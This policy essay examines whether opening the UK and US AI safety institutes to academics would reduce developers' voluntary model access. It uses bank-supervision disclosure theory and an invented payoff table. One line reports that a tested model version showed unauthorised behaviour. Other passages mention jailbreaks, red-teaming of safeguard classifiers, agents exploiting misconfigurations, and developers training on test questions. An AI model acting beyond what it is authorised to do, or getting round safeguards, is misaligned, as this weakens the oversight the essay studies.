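# Would opening AI safety institutes to academics cost them developers' voluntary cooperation?

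## The institutes, their access to models, and what opening them to academics would mean

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models for dangerous capabilities and weak safeguards but is not a regulator. The two main ones are the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Both can test some models before the public can use them, which is called pre-deployment access. The companies that train the models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, grant this access voluntarily. Academics would like to take part in the testing, or at least get enough detail to check it. One argument against letting them in is that developers would confide less in an institute that involved university researchers than they do in a small, discreet government team.

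### Two institutes without legal powers

The British government announced a Frontier AI Taskforce in April 2023 and turned it into the AI Safety Institute that November. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) said the institute would not be a regulator and would not be responsible for decisions to release a model. Its research would depend on access to frontier systems. Leading companies had already pledged "priority access" to the Taskforce, and the government said it would seek the same for the institute. The paper also said that advanced AI was "too often kept out of reach" of academics and promised that the institute would work to involve them.

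The AI Security Institute says in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* that it took its present name on 14 February 2025. It describes itself on its website as a directorate of the same department, with over 100 technical staff.

The US government announced its counterpart, the US AI Safety Institute, in November 2023 too, and put it inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's standards agency. In June 2025 the commerce secretary converted it into CAISI. The US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* kept CAISI within NIST and gave it the task of making "voluntary agreements" with developers. An executive order of 29 September 2026 told federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence", according to Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As “Super Intelligence”*.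 CAISI officially became CAISSI that autumn, but it did most of the work relevant here under the older name. Its mandate, in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, still provides for voluntary agreements.

CAISI has a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's, according to the Associated Press in *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). The Associated Press also reported in November 2026 that CAISI had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research.

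Neither institute can make a developer hand over a model. In *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) say this of AISI, which relies on the companies' goodwill. The British government's announcements in late 2026 did not change this. According to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, the prime minister, Andy Burnham, asked the companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's expertise for independent evaluation. In August 2026, the White House finalised a framework for testing frontier models, which is also voluntary. It had not released the text when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* the following month.

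CAISI signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024, when it was still the US AI Safety Institute, and has since renegotiated them, as MeriTalk reported in *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI*. Google, Microsoft and xAI signed theirs in May 2026. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

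### What developers hand over, and why it is sensitive

The finished product is a poor specimen for a test of dangerous capabilities. Its developer has trained it to refuse harmful requests and has usually put filters around it, so a tester who meets a refusal learns about the refusal and little about what the model could do without it. In *Early lessons*, the AI Security Institute therefore listed what an outside evaluator needs:

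- a "helpful only" version of the model, which has no training to refuse, alongside the version meant for release;
- the ability to switch safeguards on and off;
- access for fine-tuning, which means training the model further on examples of the tester's choosing;
- regular technical talks with the developer's own staff, covering the model's capabilities, the planned safeguards, the methods that draw out its best performance, and the results of the company's internal tests.

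AISI based this list of what it wants on experience, and did not claim to get all of it every time. In the US, NIST says that developers "frequently" give CAISI models with safeguards reduced or removed, and that the agreements support testing in classified environments.

Some of this material consists of ordinary trade secrets. A competitor could use internal results and elicitation methods to judge how good the next model is and to learn something about how to get the most from it. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology noted in 2023 that competition law and worries about intellectual property limit what AI firms can tell one another, and suggested that the institute could act as a "trusted intermediary". If the institute published everything a firm told it, the firm's rivals could read it too.

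Testers also need physical and computer security, because a model without safeguards is dangerous if it leaks or if they lose control of it. In October 2026 NIST and two US security agencies issued voluntary guidance on incidents during the training and evaluation of AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own). National Law Review's summary, *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, lists single-use infrastructure, strict limits on network connections and controls built on the assumption that agents will often find and exploit misconfigurations. A university group that wanted to run such a model on its own machines would have to match all of these measures.

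Findings can be dangerous too, because anyone who sees a prompt that defeated a safeguard can reuse it until the developer fixes the fault. AISI's tests also draw on information about how hostile actors might cause harm, some of it from the national security services. A developer's consent would not be enough to let an institute publish that information.

Of these secrets, launch timing stays sensitive for the shortest time. Outsiders who learn that a test is under way can infer that a release may be close. AISI gives code names to each main company and each pre-deployment exercise, and splits its staff into groups with named lists and need-to-know access. A rule of publishing only after launch would resolve the concern about timing but do little about the dangerous findings.

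The institutes also keep some things secret from developers. A developer that sees the test questions can train its next model on them, deliberately or by accident, which spoils the test. AISI therefore wants guarantees that developers will not log its queries, and it does not reveal its full methods to them. Some of the secrecy that frustrates academics thus protects the tests from developers.

### Six degrees of opening

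"Opening the institutes" can mean at least six things, which differ in who gets to see what and who decides what the public may read.

1. *Publishing anonymised results.* Readers learn what a model did but not which model or company it was. The institute writes the report and decides when to release it. Academics can use such results to follow the general trend and can check almost nothing.

2. *Publishing named results.* Readers now know the model, so they can set the findings beside the developer's own claims and, after release, try something similar themselves. The institute still controls the text, subject to any right of review that it has given the developer.

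3. *Releasing test methods and software.* Outsiders see how a test works and can run it on any model they can reach. The institute decides what to release, and afterwards anyone may publish what they find with it. AISI already does this with Inspect, the open-source framework in which it writes its tests. The software need not contain anything about a developer's unreleased model.

4. *Employing, seconding or funding academics under the institute's confidentiality rules.* An academic on the team sees what a civil servant with the same clearance and the same place on the list would see. The institute decides what they may publish. A grant holder working on a side question may see nothing confidential at all.

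5. *Letting vetted researchers run their own studies through the institute.* Here the researcher, having passed checks on identity, purpose and security, picks the question and sees the model's answers, perhaps without direct access to the model. Control of publication is shared, and the details matter a lot. A right to strike out a working attack is a mild restriction. If the institute or the developer can block an unwelcome conclusion, the researcher is in much the same position as an employee.

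6. *Releasing raw test records for replication.* These are the full logs: each prompt, each answer, each action an agent took, and the scores. The recipients can rescore the test and look for mistakes. They also control what they write, unless they signed terms in advance, and if the records go to everyone then nobody controls it.

Raw records are more useful to science than summaries, especially for studying agents. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, gave the Associated Press the example of an agent that books a flight. A test that checks only whether the booking exists will count a success even if the agent made a huge mistake along the way, and only the complete record of its steps would reveal the mistake. But that record may also contain the institute's private questions and a method for getting around the safeguards, so this is the hardest degree of access to grant without redaction.

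Later items on the list don't necessarily expose more than earlier ones. Releasing software can spoil a test without harming the developer. Hiring a professor adds one more person who might leak information, but it doesn't add any publications.

AISI already practises several of these. It offers grants, has former University of Oxford researchers on its staff, and published a large study of AI persuasion in the journal *Science*. It has also published results for named models, reporting that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro perform about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. CAISI has published assessments of both models too. Both are open-weight, meaning that anybody can download them, so neither institute needed the developers' permission or had any access to lose. These reports are therefore very weak evidence of what would happen if an institute published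 an unflattering report on a model that OpenAI had lent it.

### The argument in five premises

Set out in full, the case against opening goes like this. A different kind of evidence bears on each step.

1. *Access depends on developers' goodwill.* Statutes and the texts of the agreements can test this, along with cases in which somebody other than the developer granted or blocked access.

2. *Goodwill depends on discretion.* What developers and institutes have written and said is relevant here. It is weak evidence taken alone, since a company that dislikes scrutiny has every reason to say that secrecy is essential. Its conduct after a disclosure counts for more.

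3. *Academics would reduce discretion.* The thing to look for is a record of leaks and unauthorised publication where vetted outsiders have handled confidential material, in AI or in other fields.

4. *Developers would then give less.* The best test would compare access before and after an institute opened up. Formal models can show under what conditions a rational company would withdraw, and industries with voluntary reporting offer a rougher comparison.

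5. *The loss would outweigh the scientific gain.* This calls for studies of what closed testing gets wrong and of what outsiders have found when they could look. It also calls for a judgement about how much a missed danger matters compared with an unrepeatable result, and no experiment will supply that.

The first premise is mostly true, given the institutes' lack of legal powers, but it omits the US government's influence over access. In autumn 2026, the US government temporarily held up AISI's access by telling OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models until American authorities had cleared them, according to Bloomberg reporting carried in NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. An institute can lose access this way however discreet it is.

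Developers may also cooperate less out of goodwill than because they get something in return. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities through pre-deployment tests, and a developer would presumably rather hear of these from a friendly tester than from an attacker. A developer that grants access for this reason will accept some loss of discretion as long as the tests remain useful to it. But developers can instead hire private evaluation firms, whose access they can limit and whose services they can drop, as the Associated Press pointed out.

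The third premise looks weakest where academics work under the institute's own rules. Its defenders have to explain why a seconded professor is a greater risk than a permanent official with the same clearance, or one who used to work for a rival developer. The premise is close to true by definition for the release of raw records. An argument that succeeds against releasing full logs may therefore fail completely against secondments, and anyone who uses it against "openness" in general has to defend all five premises for each of the six degrees of openness.

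### Refusal and shallower cooperation

"Developers would then give less" can mean two things. A developer might refuse to let the institute test its models at all. Or it might keep cooperating but in less depth, by giving access later, allowing less time for testing, withholding the helpful-only version, or sharing fewer internal results.

Developers are probably more likely to limit testing than to refuse it outright, because refusal tends to become news. A company that cuts a test from four weeks to one can still truthfully announce that a government institute examined its model before launch.

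The effect on the science could still be large, because a developer that shortens the testing schedule can rule out the deepest tests without refusing anything. *Early lessons* describes three tiers of testing that the AI Security Institute (AISI) was piloting. The light tier consists of automated tests and takes one to two weeks, including checks and reporting. AISI warned that it gives low confidence that the testers have seen the most the model can do. The standard tier adds manual work, such as developing new ways to attack the safeguards, and the tests alone take one to two weeks. The deepest tier uses full teams of experts, sometimes with trials of how much the model helps human users, and can take several weeks.

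Outsiders would struggle to notice if developers quietly reduced the depth of testing they allowed. NIST's figure of more than 40 evaluations counts shallow and thorough tests alike. To detect a loss of depth, a researcher would need to know when access began for each test, how long it lasted, which versions the institute received and what internal information came with them. If tests continue without a break after an institute publishes something awkward, that is good evidence that developers won't refuse access completely, but much weaker evidence that they won't quietly reduce its depth.

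## What institutes and developers say the access depends on

Only the developer and the institute know exactly what passed between them before a test, so much of the evidence about why developers cooperate is their own testimony. That testimony is good evidence for some purposes. AISI presumably describes its own publication policy correctly, and a developer that admits government testers got past its safeguards had a reason to hide it. But neither party knows for certain what developers would do if an institute let academics in, and both have an interest in the answer, because developers would mostly like less scrutiny and institutes would like to keep receiving models.

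### AISI's policy on publication

In February 2024, three months after its launch, AISI said in *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* that it keeps the details of its methods confidential because someone who knew them could manipulate the tests. It aims to publish "a select portion" of its results, with restrictions on proprietary, sensitive and national security information.

Most of this has little to do with developers' trust. The secrecy about methods is partly a defence against developers, and the national security restrictions would remain even if every developer agreed to full publication. "Proprietary" does include trade secrets that a company would not want published, but AISI did not say who decides what is proprietary, or whether a developer may read a report before publication and ask for cuts. This makes it hard to judge how much the companies' goodwill affects what is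 published.

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology had sounded more open when it founded the institute. It wanted "publicly accountable evaluations" and promised to make the institute's work available to the world, though it also said it would share results "as appropriate". The UK government similarly qualified the plans from that month's Bletchley Park summit, saying that governments would share results with other countries where they could do so "safely, securely and appropriately".

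The department wanted an institute partly because companies did most of the testing of advanced models themselves, and neither governments nor outsiders could verify the results. AISI partly solved this problem for the British government. AISI has no model to sell, but when it publishes a result without its method, everyone else finds that result about as hard to verify as one published by a company.

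AISI published its first technical results in May 2024, from tests of models that were already public. It still declined to name the models or the companies that had made them, according to Computer Weekly's *UK AI Safety Institute to open San Francisco branch*. Since the models were already out, it can't have been guarding a launch date. It may have wanted to avoid ranking the companies, or to spare them embarrassment, since it had found that even basic "jailbreaks" (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training) worked on their models. That would suggest that AISI thought the companies' goodwill depended on discretion, but I know of no statement to that effect.

 

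AISI's chair, Ian Hogarth, wrote in its *Fourth progress report* (2024), published with those results, that leading companies had shown "real engagement" with testing before release. He also introduced Chris Summerfield, an Oxford professor of cognitive neuroscience, as one of the institute's research directors, so AISI was publicising an academic's senior role while asking companies for unreleased models. Hogarth had reason to make the companies sound keen, and he promised details of the pre-deployment tests only "in due course". Still, AISI would have been unlikely to publicise the appointment if developers had objected to professors as such. The appointment is much weaker evidence of how developers would react to academics running their own studies, because a research director works under the institute's rules.

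### No power to stop a launch

AISI has always stressed how little power it has over companies. It called itself a "secondary check" in its 2024 policy, declined to designate any system as safe and gave its feedback without warranty. The obvious reason for these disclaimers is that the tests are immature and AISI doesn't want to be blamed if a model it tested causes harm.

The disclaimers probably also make cooperation easier, since a developer risks much less by giving model access to a body that can't ban the model. The main penalty an institute without legal powers can impose is the embarrassment of an unfavourable report, so developers have good reason to care who writes the reports and when they come out. This supports the argument for discretion, although AISI has not put it this way.

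In Parliament, AISI's leaders and ministers explained why the government should test models, but said less about what companies wanted in return. In the Communications and Digital Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023), Hogarth told the House of Lords that the country should not rely on companies "marking their own homework". He was then eleven weeks into building the institute's predecessor and needed to justify it. He also said Britain had coped well with the arrival of in vitro fertilisation partly because its universities knew so much about it, whereas private companies had driven most of the recent progress in AI.

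Two months later Sam Cannicott, an official in the science department, told the same Communications and Digital Committee that industry did almost all the evaluation of the leading models and that the institute would give the government "an independent view". Viscount Camrose, the minister for AI, said that part of the institute's budget went on a highly secure working environment. A developer might well require this before handing over a model, but Camrose did not say that any had.

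A House of Commons committee had trouble getting a meeting with AISI. Its chair, Byrne (2026), in *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, complained to the institute's director that AISI had not confirmed a July request until September, when it proposed a date on which members would be away. This may have been only poor scheduling.

### What CAISI has disclosed about its agreements

When CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, it said they covered testing before release, assessment afterwards and other research. It said they would also support information-sharing and "voluntary product improvements", and help the government understand what AI can do and the state of international competition. The announcement contains nothing about who owns the results, whether a developer can review or veto a report, how long confidentiality lasts, or whether anyone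 outside government may take part.

Evaluators from across the US government may join CAISI's tests, and they give regular feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of national security experts from several agencies. Developers have therefore agreed to involve people outside CAISI's own staff. All of these people work for the government, and a company might trust an official from another agency with things it would not show a professor. But the agreements evidently don't depend on keeping the number of testers as low as possible.

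CAISI also renegotiated its earlier agreements to align them with the commerce secretary's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan. The government changed the terms and kept the partnerships, which is weak evidence that it could add a clause about outside researchers without losing them. But CAISI did not say which terms had changed, and the companies may have preferred the new ones. CAISI also had something to offer them, because the commerce secretary had made it industry's main government contact for testing commercial AI.

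The provision for classified testing makes academic access harder, because an academic without a security clearance cannot attend a test in a classified environment even if the developer does not object.

### What developers say they gain

Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes the exchange in detail from a developer's side. Anthropic gave both institutes access at various stages of a model's development. The testers worked with versions ranging from unprotected to fully safeguarded, and with prototypes of safeguards not yet in use. They also received documents on how the safeguards worked, a record of known weaknesses, and the detailed policy on which requests the model should refuse.

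Much of the work concerned Anthropic's classifiers, programs that monitor for attempts to get round a model's safeguards. The testers could see the classifiers' scores, so they could tell how close an attack had come to succeeding and adjust the next one. At critical times the testers and Anthropic were in touch every day.

In return, Anthropic learned about weaknesses it could fix, and in one case it restructured its safeguards instead of fixing a single flaw. It concluded that testers find subtler faults when they have deeper access, and that they find more in a long collaboration than in a one-off test. It said governments were especially useful because they know about cybersecurity, intelligence analysis and how attackers are likely to behave.

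Anthropic wrote much more about expertise than about discretion. It did call the recipients of its internal documents "trusted government red-teamers" (red-teamers attack a system to find its faults). The word "trusted" implies some understanding about what they would do with the material, but Anthropic named no confidentiality terms and did not discuss academics. If it mainly wants expertise, an academic who is very good at breaking classifiers has much more to offer than one who only wants data for a paper.

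The post is also publicity. Anthropic chose which weaknesses to describe, and it could present them as problems it had fixed or was fixing. Still, the post shows that a developer will publish unflattering findings from a confidential test when it controls the timing and the wording. Developers may care more about that control than about secrecy itself. If so, this would be a bigger problem for academics who insist on the final say over their papers than for those who can accept a delay.

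OpenAI published its own account at about the same time. NIST (2025) said that both companies had described "concrete security improvements" from CAISI's work with AISI. AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* says that both companies gave the institute the in-depth access it needed, including tools and non-public details of safeguards. It says the work was meant to inform governments about risks and to help developers secure their systems. The institutes want to look useful to companies and the companies want to look responsible, so both had a reason to be complimentary, but the fixes are a real benefit.

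Anthropic also works with testers outside government. Its *Voluntary commitments* lists METR, an independent research organisation, alongside AISI and CAISI, and in its 2025 account the company praised public bug bounties, which reward people for reporting faults, for drawing on a wide pool of talent. Anthropic evidently does not object to outsiders as such, but it decides what each of them gets, and an institute that brought in its own academics would take some of that decision away from the company.

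Stability AI, a smaller developer, went further in 2023. Its representative Ben Brooks told the Communications and Digital Committee that one of the company's language models had been publicly tested at an event in Las Vegas, where researchers sent hundreds of thousands of messages to try to provoke bad behaviour. Stability AI promoted models that anyone could download, so it had less to keep secret than OpenAI or Anthropic and a commercial reason to speak well of openness.

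### The reasons given for withholding Mythos 5.1

In September 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 without letting AISI test it first. According to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, AISI said in a published letter that Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the US had access to the model. Bloomberg reported, in a story carried by NDTV Profit, that Anthropic gave AISI no explanation. Both may be true, since a rule against foreign access explains little without a reason for applying it to a friendly government's testers.

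Nationality can't fully explain the lack of access either. Ticong (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* that Anthropic had also restricted the previous version to selected American organisations, but AISI had still been able to test it. AISI had reported unauthorised behaviour by that version a few weeks before, so Anthropic may have been privately annoyed. The Cabinet Office gave no hint of a quarrel. It said in ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* that AISI was still working closely with Anthropic and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the week before.

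In October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He spoke of trust, but he meant the long-standing relationship between Britain and the United States. NDTV Profit reported that he credited a recent summit with bringing ministers and technology executives together. He also said that a country reliant on somebody else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". Narayan had reportedly lobbied for the change, so he had a reason to credit diplomacy. None of these public explanations mentions a leak from AISI or the presence of academics there.

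### The institutes' common standard of openness

On paper, the institutes accept a standard close to the one academics want. Britain and the United States belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which has ten members and was formerly the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. According to AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, the members agreed after a meeting in San Diego in 2025 that evaluations should be "transparent and, in principle, repeatable". Evaluators should explain their methods and choices so that others can replicate the results and analysis. They should also estimate their uncertainty and use checks such as reading test transcripts.

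An institute could satisfy the words "in principle" by describing its test of an unreleased model in enough detail for anyone with the same model and questions to repeat it, even if no outsider had either. The members also left open what information evaluators should share. They saw a tension between being open about methods and the risk of helping someone reproduce a dangerous capability, and thought it would matter less for harmless capabilities. The summary does not give developers' goodwill as a reason for withholding information, even though people from the AI industry took part in the discussions. However, companies would be unlikely to air complaints in a public summary.

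The network's statement isn't binding, and endorsing good science in general terms commits an institute to little. The statement is still hard to reconcile with AISI's 2024 policy, because an institute can't keep the details of its methods confidential and also report them fully enough for others to replicate the work. It could keep them confidential for dangerous capabilities and report them in full for harmless ones, which would open part of its work to academics without exposing the most sensitive part. AISI is coordinating the network in 2026 and has promised more detailed guidance.

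When Hogarth called for a network of institutes in 2024, he said it would make it simpler for companies to deal with many countries. Every additional tester takes up the time of a developer's staff, and a few dozen universities with separate access would take up a lot of it. That is a sensible objection to separate access, but it is much weaker against academics who work through an institute that is already running the test.

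### Silence about academics

The *Fourth progress report*, Anthropic's 2025 account, CAISI's 2026 announcement and the founding paper contain no warning that admitting academics would end or reduce access. In the paper where it asked for access, the department also promised to involve academics more.

This silence is weak evidence. A company gains nothing by announcing that it would withdraw from safety tests if academics joined, and it can tell an institute so privately. An institute that admitted to excluding academics to please developers would damage its claim to independence. Anthropic and CAISI were also writing about cooperation between companies and governments, so they had little reason to mention academics. However, an institute criticized for secrecy could defend itself by quoting a developer's warning, so it would have a reason to publish one if it had received it.

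The texts of the agreements would be far better evidence than any of these statements. A clause limiting testing to government employees, or letting a developer withdraw if the institute shared material with outsiders, would show that developers had made exclusion a condition. One allowing contractors or seconded researchers under the same confidentiality rules would show that developers could accept the involvement of at least some academics.

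## Models of when disclosure drives away voluntary cooperation

Bank supervisors debated this question long before AI institutes existed. Examiners study an American bank's books and management and rate it from one (best) to five (worst), but they share the rating only with the bank's top managers. Investors would like to see it too, and economists at the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, have modelled what might happen if they could. These models are probably the closest existing thing to a theory of how openness would affect an AI institute. Unlike an AI developer, though, a bank can't refuse to be examined. The models describe how honest a bank will be with its examiners, so they bear on how fully a developer would cooperate but not on whether it would cooperate at all.

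### Why publication makes banks less candid

Edward Prescott, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, argued for secrecy in *Should Bank Supervisors Disclose Information About Their Banks?* (2008). Prescott and Slivinski (2009) explained the mechanism without the algebra in *The Costs and Benefits of Bank Supervisory Disclosure*. A supervisor can't see everything, so it depends partly on what the bank tells it. A bank that reports a problem already faces action from the supervisor, and if the supervisor publishes the information, the bank also faces a market reaction. Publication therefore discourages weak banks, but not healthy ones, from sharing information, and the supervisor learns less about the banks it most needs to know about. It can gather the facts itself, but at greater expense.

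By the same logic, publication does little harm if the supervisor can learn what it needs without the bank's help, or if the market would barely react. Prescott and Slivinski also made an exception for examinations meant to reassure the public, such as the 2009 stress tests of large banks.

An AI safety institute can't test a model it doesn't have, but once it has the model, it can discover a lot that the developer never mentioned. Publication should therefore most discourage developers from sharing what only they can supply, such as internal test results and documents about known weaknesses.

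In an article for the Philadelphia Fed (2014), Yaron Leitner considered both whether to publish information and how much. *Disclosure of Stress Test Results* (Berlin, 2015) summarises two of Leitner's formal models. In one, traders report their trades to an exchange, which may do best to keep the reports private so that traders report truthfully. This works only if traders face a large enough risk that the other side of a trade will default. In the other, which Leitner wrote with Itay Goldstein, the regulator reveals just enough to identify the seriously troubled banks without shutting every weak bank out of the market where banks trade with one another.

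An institute could copy that second idea by naming a model only when a finding passed a fixed level of danger. Developers whose models had only minor faults would still have reason to be candid. The drawback for a safety test is that the developer with the most dangerous model would have the strongest reason to hide something.

Financial economists Hamid Mehran and Chester Spatt complained in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Let the Light Shine on Bank Supervisors' Examination Ratings* (2024) that Prescott had left out any benefit from publication. If investors put useful pressure on weak banks, they argued, supervisors should publish and raise the penalties for being untruthful. They also called the fear of bank runs a likely myth, because supervisory information had leaked in 2023 and 2024 without causing one. But the absence of a run only shows how depositors behaved, and Prescott's worry was that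 bankers would be less frank with examiners. An AI institute also couldn't raise penalties as they proposed, because it has no power of its own to punish a developer for withholding information.

### What the supervisor pays for candour

Mitchell Berlin, of the Philadelphia Fed, agreed with Prescott that publication makes banks less candid, but found that secrecy has a drawback too. In his model, a bank knows privately whether it is strong or weak. A weak bank will be badly run unless its shareholders have enough of their own money at stake, so the supervisor wants it to raise more capital, which is expensive. The supervisor can check the bank itself, and learns the truth with probability *m*. If it catches a bank lying, the most it can do is make the bank raise the capital it should have raised anyway.

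A weak bank therefore loses nothing by lying, and has some chance of getting away with it. To obtain a confession, the supervisor must offer at least as good a chance to a bank that tells the truth:

*p*(weak) ≥ (1 − *m*) × *p*(strong)

Here *p*(weak) and *p*(strong) are the chances that the supervisor excuses a bank from the extra capital when the bank reports that it is weak or strong. Suppose that checks uncover the truth 70% of the time and that the supervisor always excuses banks that appear strong. To get honest answers, it must then give banks that admit they are weak a 30% chance of avoiding the extra capital, even though it knows they are in trouble.

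A supervisor that publishes gets no confessions in this model. It has to check every bank, and when a check finds nothing it makes the bank raise capital just in case, even though many such banks are strong. Berlin's condition for publication to be the better policy comes down to this:

(1 − *m*) × (*F* − *K*) ≥ *q* × *c*

*F* is the expected harm from going easy on weak banks, *K* is the cost of demanding capital from every bank whose check was inconclusive, *q* is the chance that a bank is weak, and *c* is the cost of a check. Publication does better when checks are cheap. It also does better when they are unreliable, because a supervisor with unreliable checks has to be very lenient to get banks to tell the truth.

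AISI can't order a developer to raise capital or delay a launch, but it can go easy on one in its reports. An institute that depended on candour might soften its wording or not press a developer to fix something, and outsiders couldn't tell. Goldstein and Sapra (2014), in *Should Banks’ Stress Test Results be Disclosed?*, count it as a benefit of publication that people can judge the supervisor as well as the bank. Supervisors told Mehran and Spatt that examiners sometimes put off a downgrade for several quarters for fear of being wrong. Even Prescott and Slivinski thought the supervisor might need to be audited after a bank failed. An institute could similarly open its confidential file to academics after a serious incident, but developers would know this in advance and might put less in the file.

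AISI has warned that its quickest tests give low confidence. That means a low *m*, which favours publication in Berlin's model. But the model is an imperfect guide here, because Berlin's supervisor can make its check without the bank's help. A developer can lower an institute's *m* by allowing less time for testing or withholding the version without safeguards, so publishing more could make unreliable tests worse.

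In Berlin's model, secrecy would always be the better policy if the supervisor could punish lying heavily, because it could then get honest reports from banks while giving up almost nothing in return. Mehran and Spatt want both heavy penalties and publication. They reach a different answer because they expect investors to force badly run banks to change, whereas the investors in Berlin's model only decide what to charge banks for funding. For AI institutes, the equivalent question is whether outside researchers would find or correct anything that the institutes' own staff would not.

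Much of the other theory on bank disclosure concerns panics. The Smith School of Business describes the economist Chaigneau's view that regulators should withhold individual banks' results in good times, to avoid starting a run on the weaker ones. AI developers have no depositors, so this argument applies much less to them than Goldstein and Sapra's warning that managers may make short-sighted decisions to pass a published test. A developer can train a model to do well on whatever the institute reports. An institute can still publish its results if it keeps the test itself secret, as AISI already does, which partly addresses this problem. According to Leitner and Williams, Federal Reserve officials give the same reason for hiding the models they use in stress tests.

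### When silence looks like bad news

An older result points towards openness. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each showed that a seller who knows the quality of a product, and can prove it at no cost, will reveal it even if no law requires this. Buyers know the seller could have offered proof, so they take silence as a bad sign.

In a simple example, five banks are rated from one (best) to five (worst), with one bank at each rating, and each is free to publish its own. If none does, investors assume that each is a three, the average. The banks rated one and two can do better by publishing, so they do. The silent banks now average four, so the bank rated three publishes too. That leaves an average of 4.5, so the bank rated four also publishes. Only the bank rated five is still silent, and everyone can work out its rating.

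Prescott and Slivinski used this reasoning to defend a legal ban on banks publishing their own ratings. They pointed out that if banks with good ratings can publish them, the supervisor protects no bank by keeping ratings secret. By that standard, confidentiality at the AI institutes is already incomplete, since Anthropic and OpenAI have both published accounts of what government testers found. If such accounts became routine, a developer that published nothing would start to look like it had something to hide.

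Some of the conditions for this hold in model testing. The public knows that the large developers test their own models, so none can pretend to have nothing to disclose. The public can also find out when a model has not had a government test, as happened with Mythos 5.1.

Other conditions fail. A bank's rating is a single number backed by the supervisor, whereas a developer chooses what to report about a test, and readers can't check its account. AISI declines to call any system safe, so a developer with a good result has no certificate to show. Proving a result can also harm a developer by exposing trade secrets or a working attack, and even modest harm can stop the process early. If publishing harmed each of the five banks as much as losing 0.8 of a rating point, the bank rated four would no longer publish, and investors couldn't tell it from the worst. A developer may also have an innocent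 reason for silence, such as a rule against foreign access. And people may disagree about which results are good. A minister may be alarmed that a model is excellent at finding software flaws, while a customer may want to buy it.

The result is weakest for depth of testing. Hardly any developer fully discloses how long a test lasted or which versions it covered, so omitting these details doesn't arouse suspicion.

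### A developer's decision in invented numbers

Suppose that a developer can give an institute deep access, with several weeks of testing and a version without safeguards, or shallow access, with one week and only the release version. It can also refuse. It will cooperate if

feedback + credibility + avoided penalties for refusal > expected losses from leaks + expected losses from damaging publication

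and it will choose the level of access that leaves it best off. Every number in this example is invented, and serves only to show how the parts interact.

In this model, a leak would cost the developer $200 million after deep access and $50 million after shallow access. The chance of a leak is 2% at a closed institute, 3% at one that admits a few vetted researchers, and 8% at one that admits many academics. A damaging publication costs $20 million, or $10 million if a delay gives the developer time to fix the fault. After deep access, the chance of a damaging publication is 10% at the closed institute, 20% with a few vetted researchers, and 30% with many academics. Shallow access halves these publication chances. If the developer refuses access, its payoff is zero.

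| Invented figures in $ million (deep / shallow access) | Closed institute | Many academics | Few vetted researchers, delayed publication | Many academics, refusals made public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback | 10 / 3 | 12 / 4 | 12 / 4 | 12 / 4 |
| Credibility | 4 / 4 | 6 / 6 | 5 / 5 | 6 / 6 |
| Avoided penalties for refusal | 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 | 8 / 8 |
| Expected loss from leaks | 4 / 1 | 16 / 4 | 6 / 1.5 | 16 / 4 |
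| Expected loss from publication | 2 / 1 | 6 / 3 | 2 / 1 | 6 / 3 |
| Net value | 9 / 6 | −3 / 4 | 10 / 7.5 | 4 / 11 |
| Developer's choice | Deep | Shallow | Deep | Shallow |

The closed institute gets deep access. When it admits many academics, the developer keeps cooperating but gives only shallow access, which carries less risk and earns just as much credibility because the public can't see the difference. In that case, the developer stops giving deep access once the chance of a leak passes about 3.3%, but doesn't refuse to cooperate until it passes 16%. Between these thresholds, the institute can truthfully report that no developer has left, even though it has lost deep access.

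A few vetted researchers do slightly better than the closed institute in this example, but only because the example assumes they improve the feedback and add credibility. Without those gains, deep access would be worth 7 to the developer instead of 10. The developer would still choose it over shallow access, which would be worth 5.5. With the numbers in the table, however, the developer would go back to shallow access if vetting left a leak risk above about 4.7%.

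Publicising refusals makes cooperation of either kind worth $7 million more. The developer now refuses only when the chance of a leak exceeds 30%, instead of 16%. But it still switches from deep to shallow access at 3.3%, because shallow access avoids the penalty just as well. To keep deep access beyond that point, the institute would have to publicise shallow access too. Suppose that a developer known to have given only shallow access earned $2 million in credibility instead of $6 million, and avoided only $1 million of the penalty instead of $8 million. Shallow access would then be worth nothing, and the developer would choose deep access, worth $4 million, even with many academics involved.

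### Rivals and the threat of a law

The penalty for refusing depends on what other developers do, although it is fixed in the table. If every rival lets the institute test its models, a developer that refuses stands out, and customers may wonder why it refused. Refusing carries almost no penalty if no rival cooperates, and a developer that does cooperate may launch later than competitors that skipped the tests.

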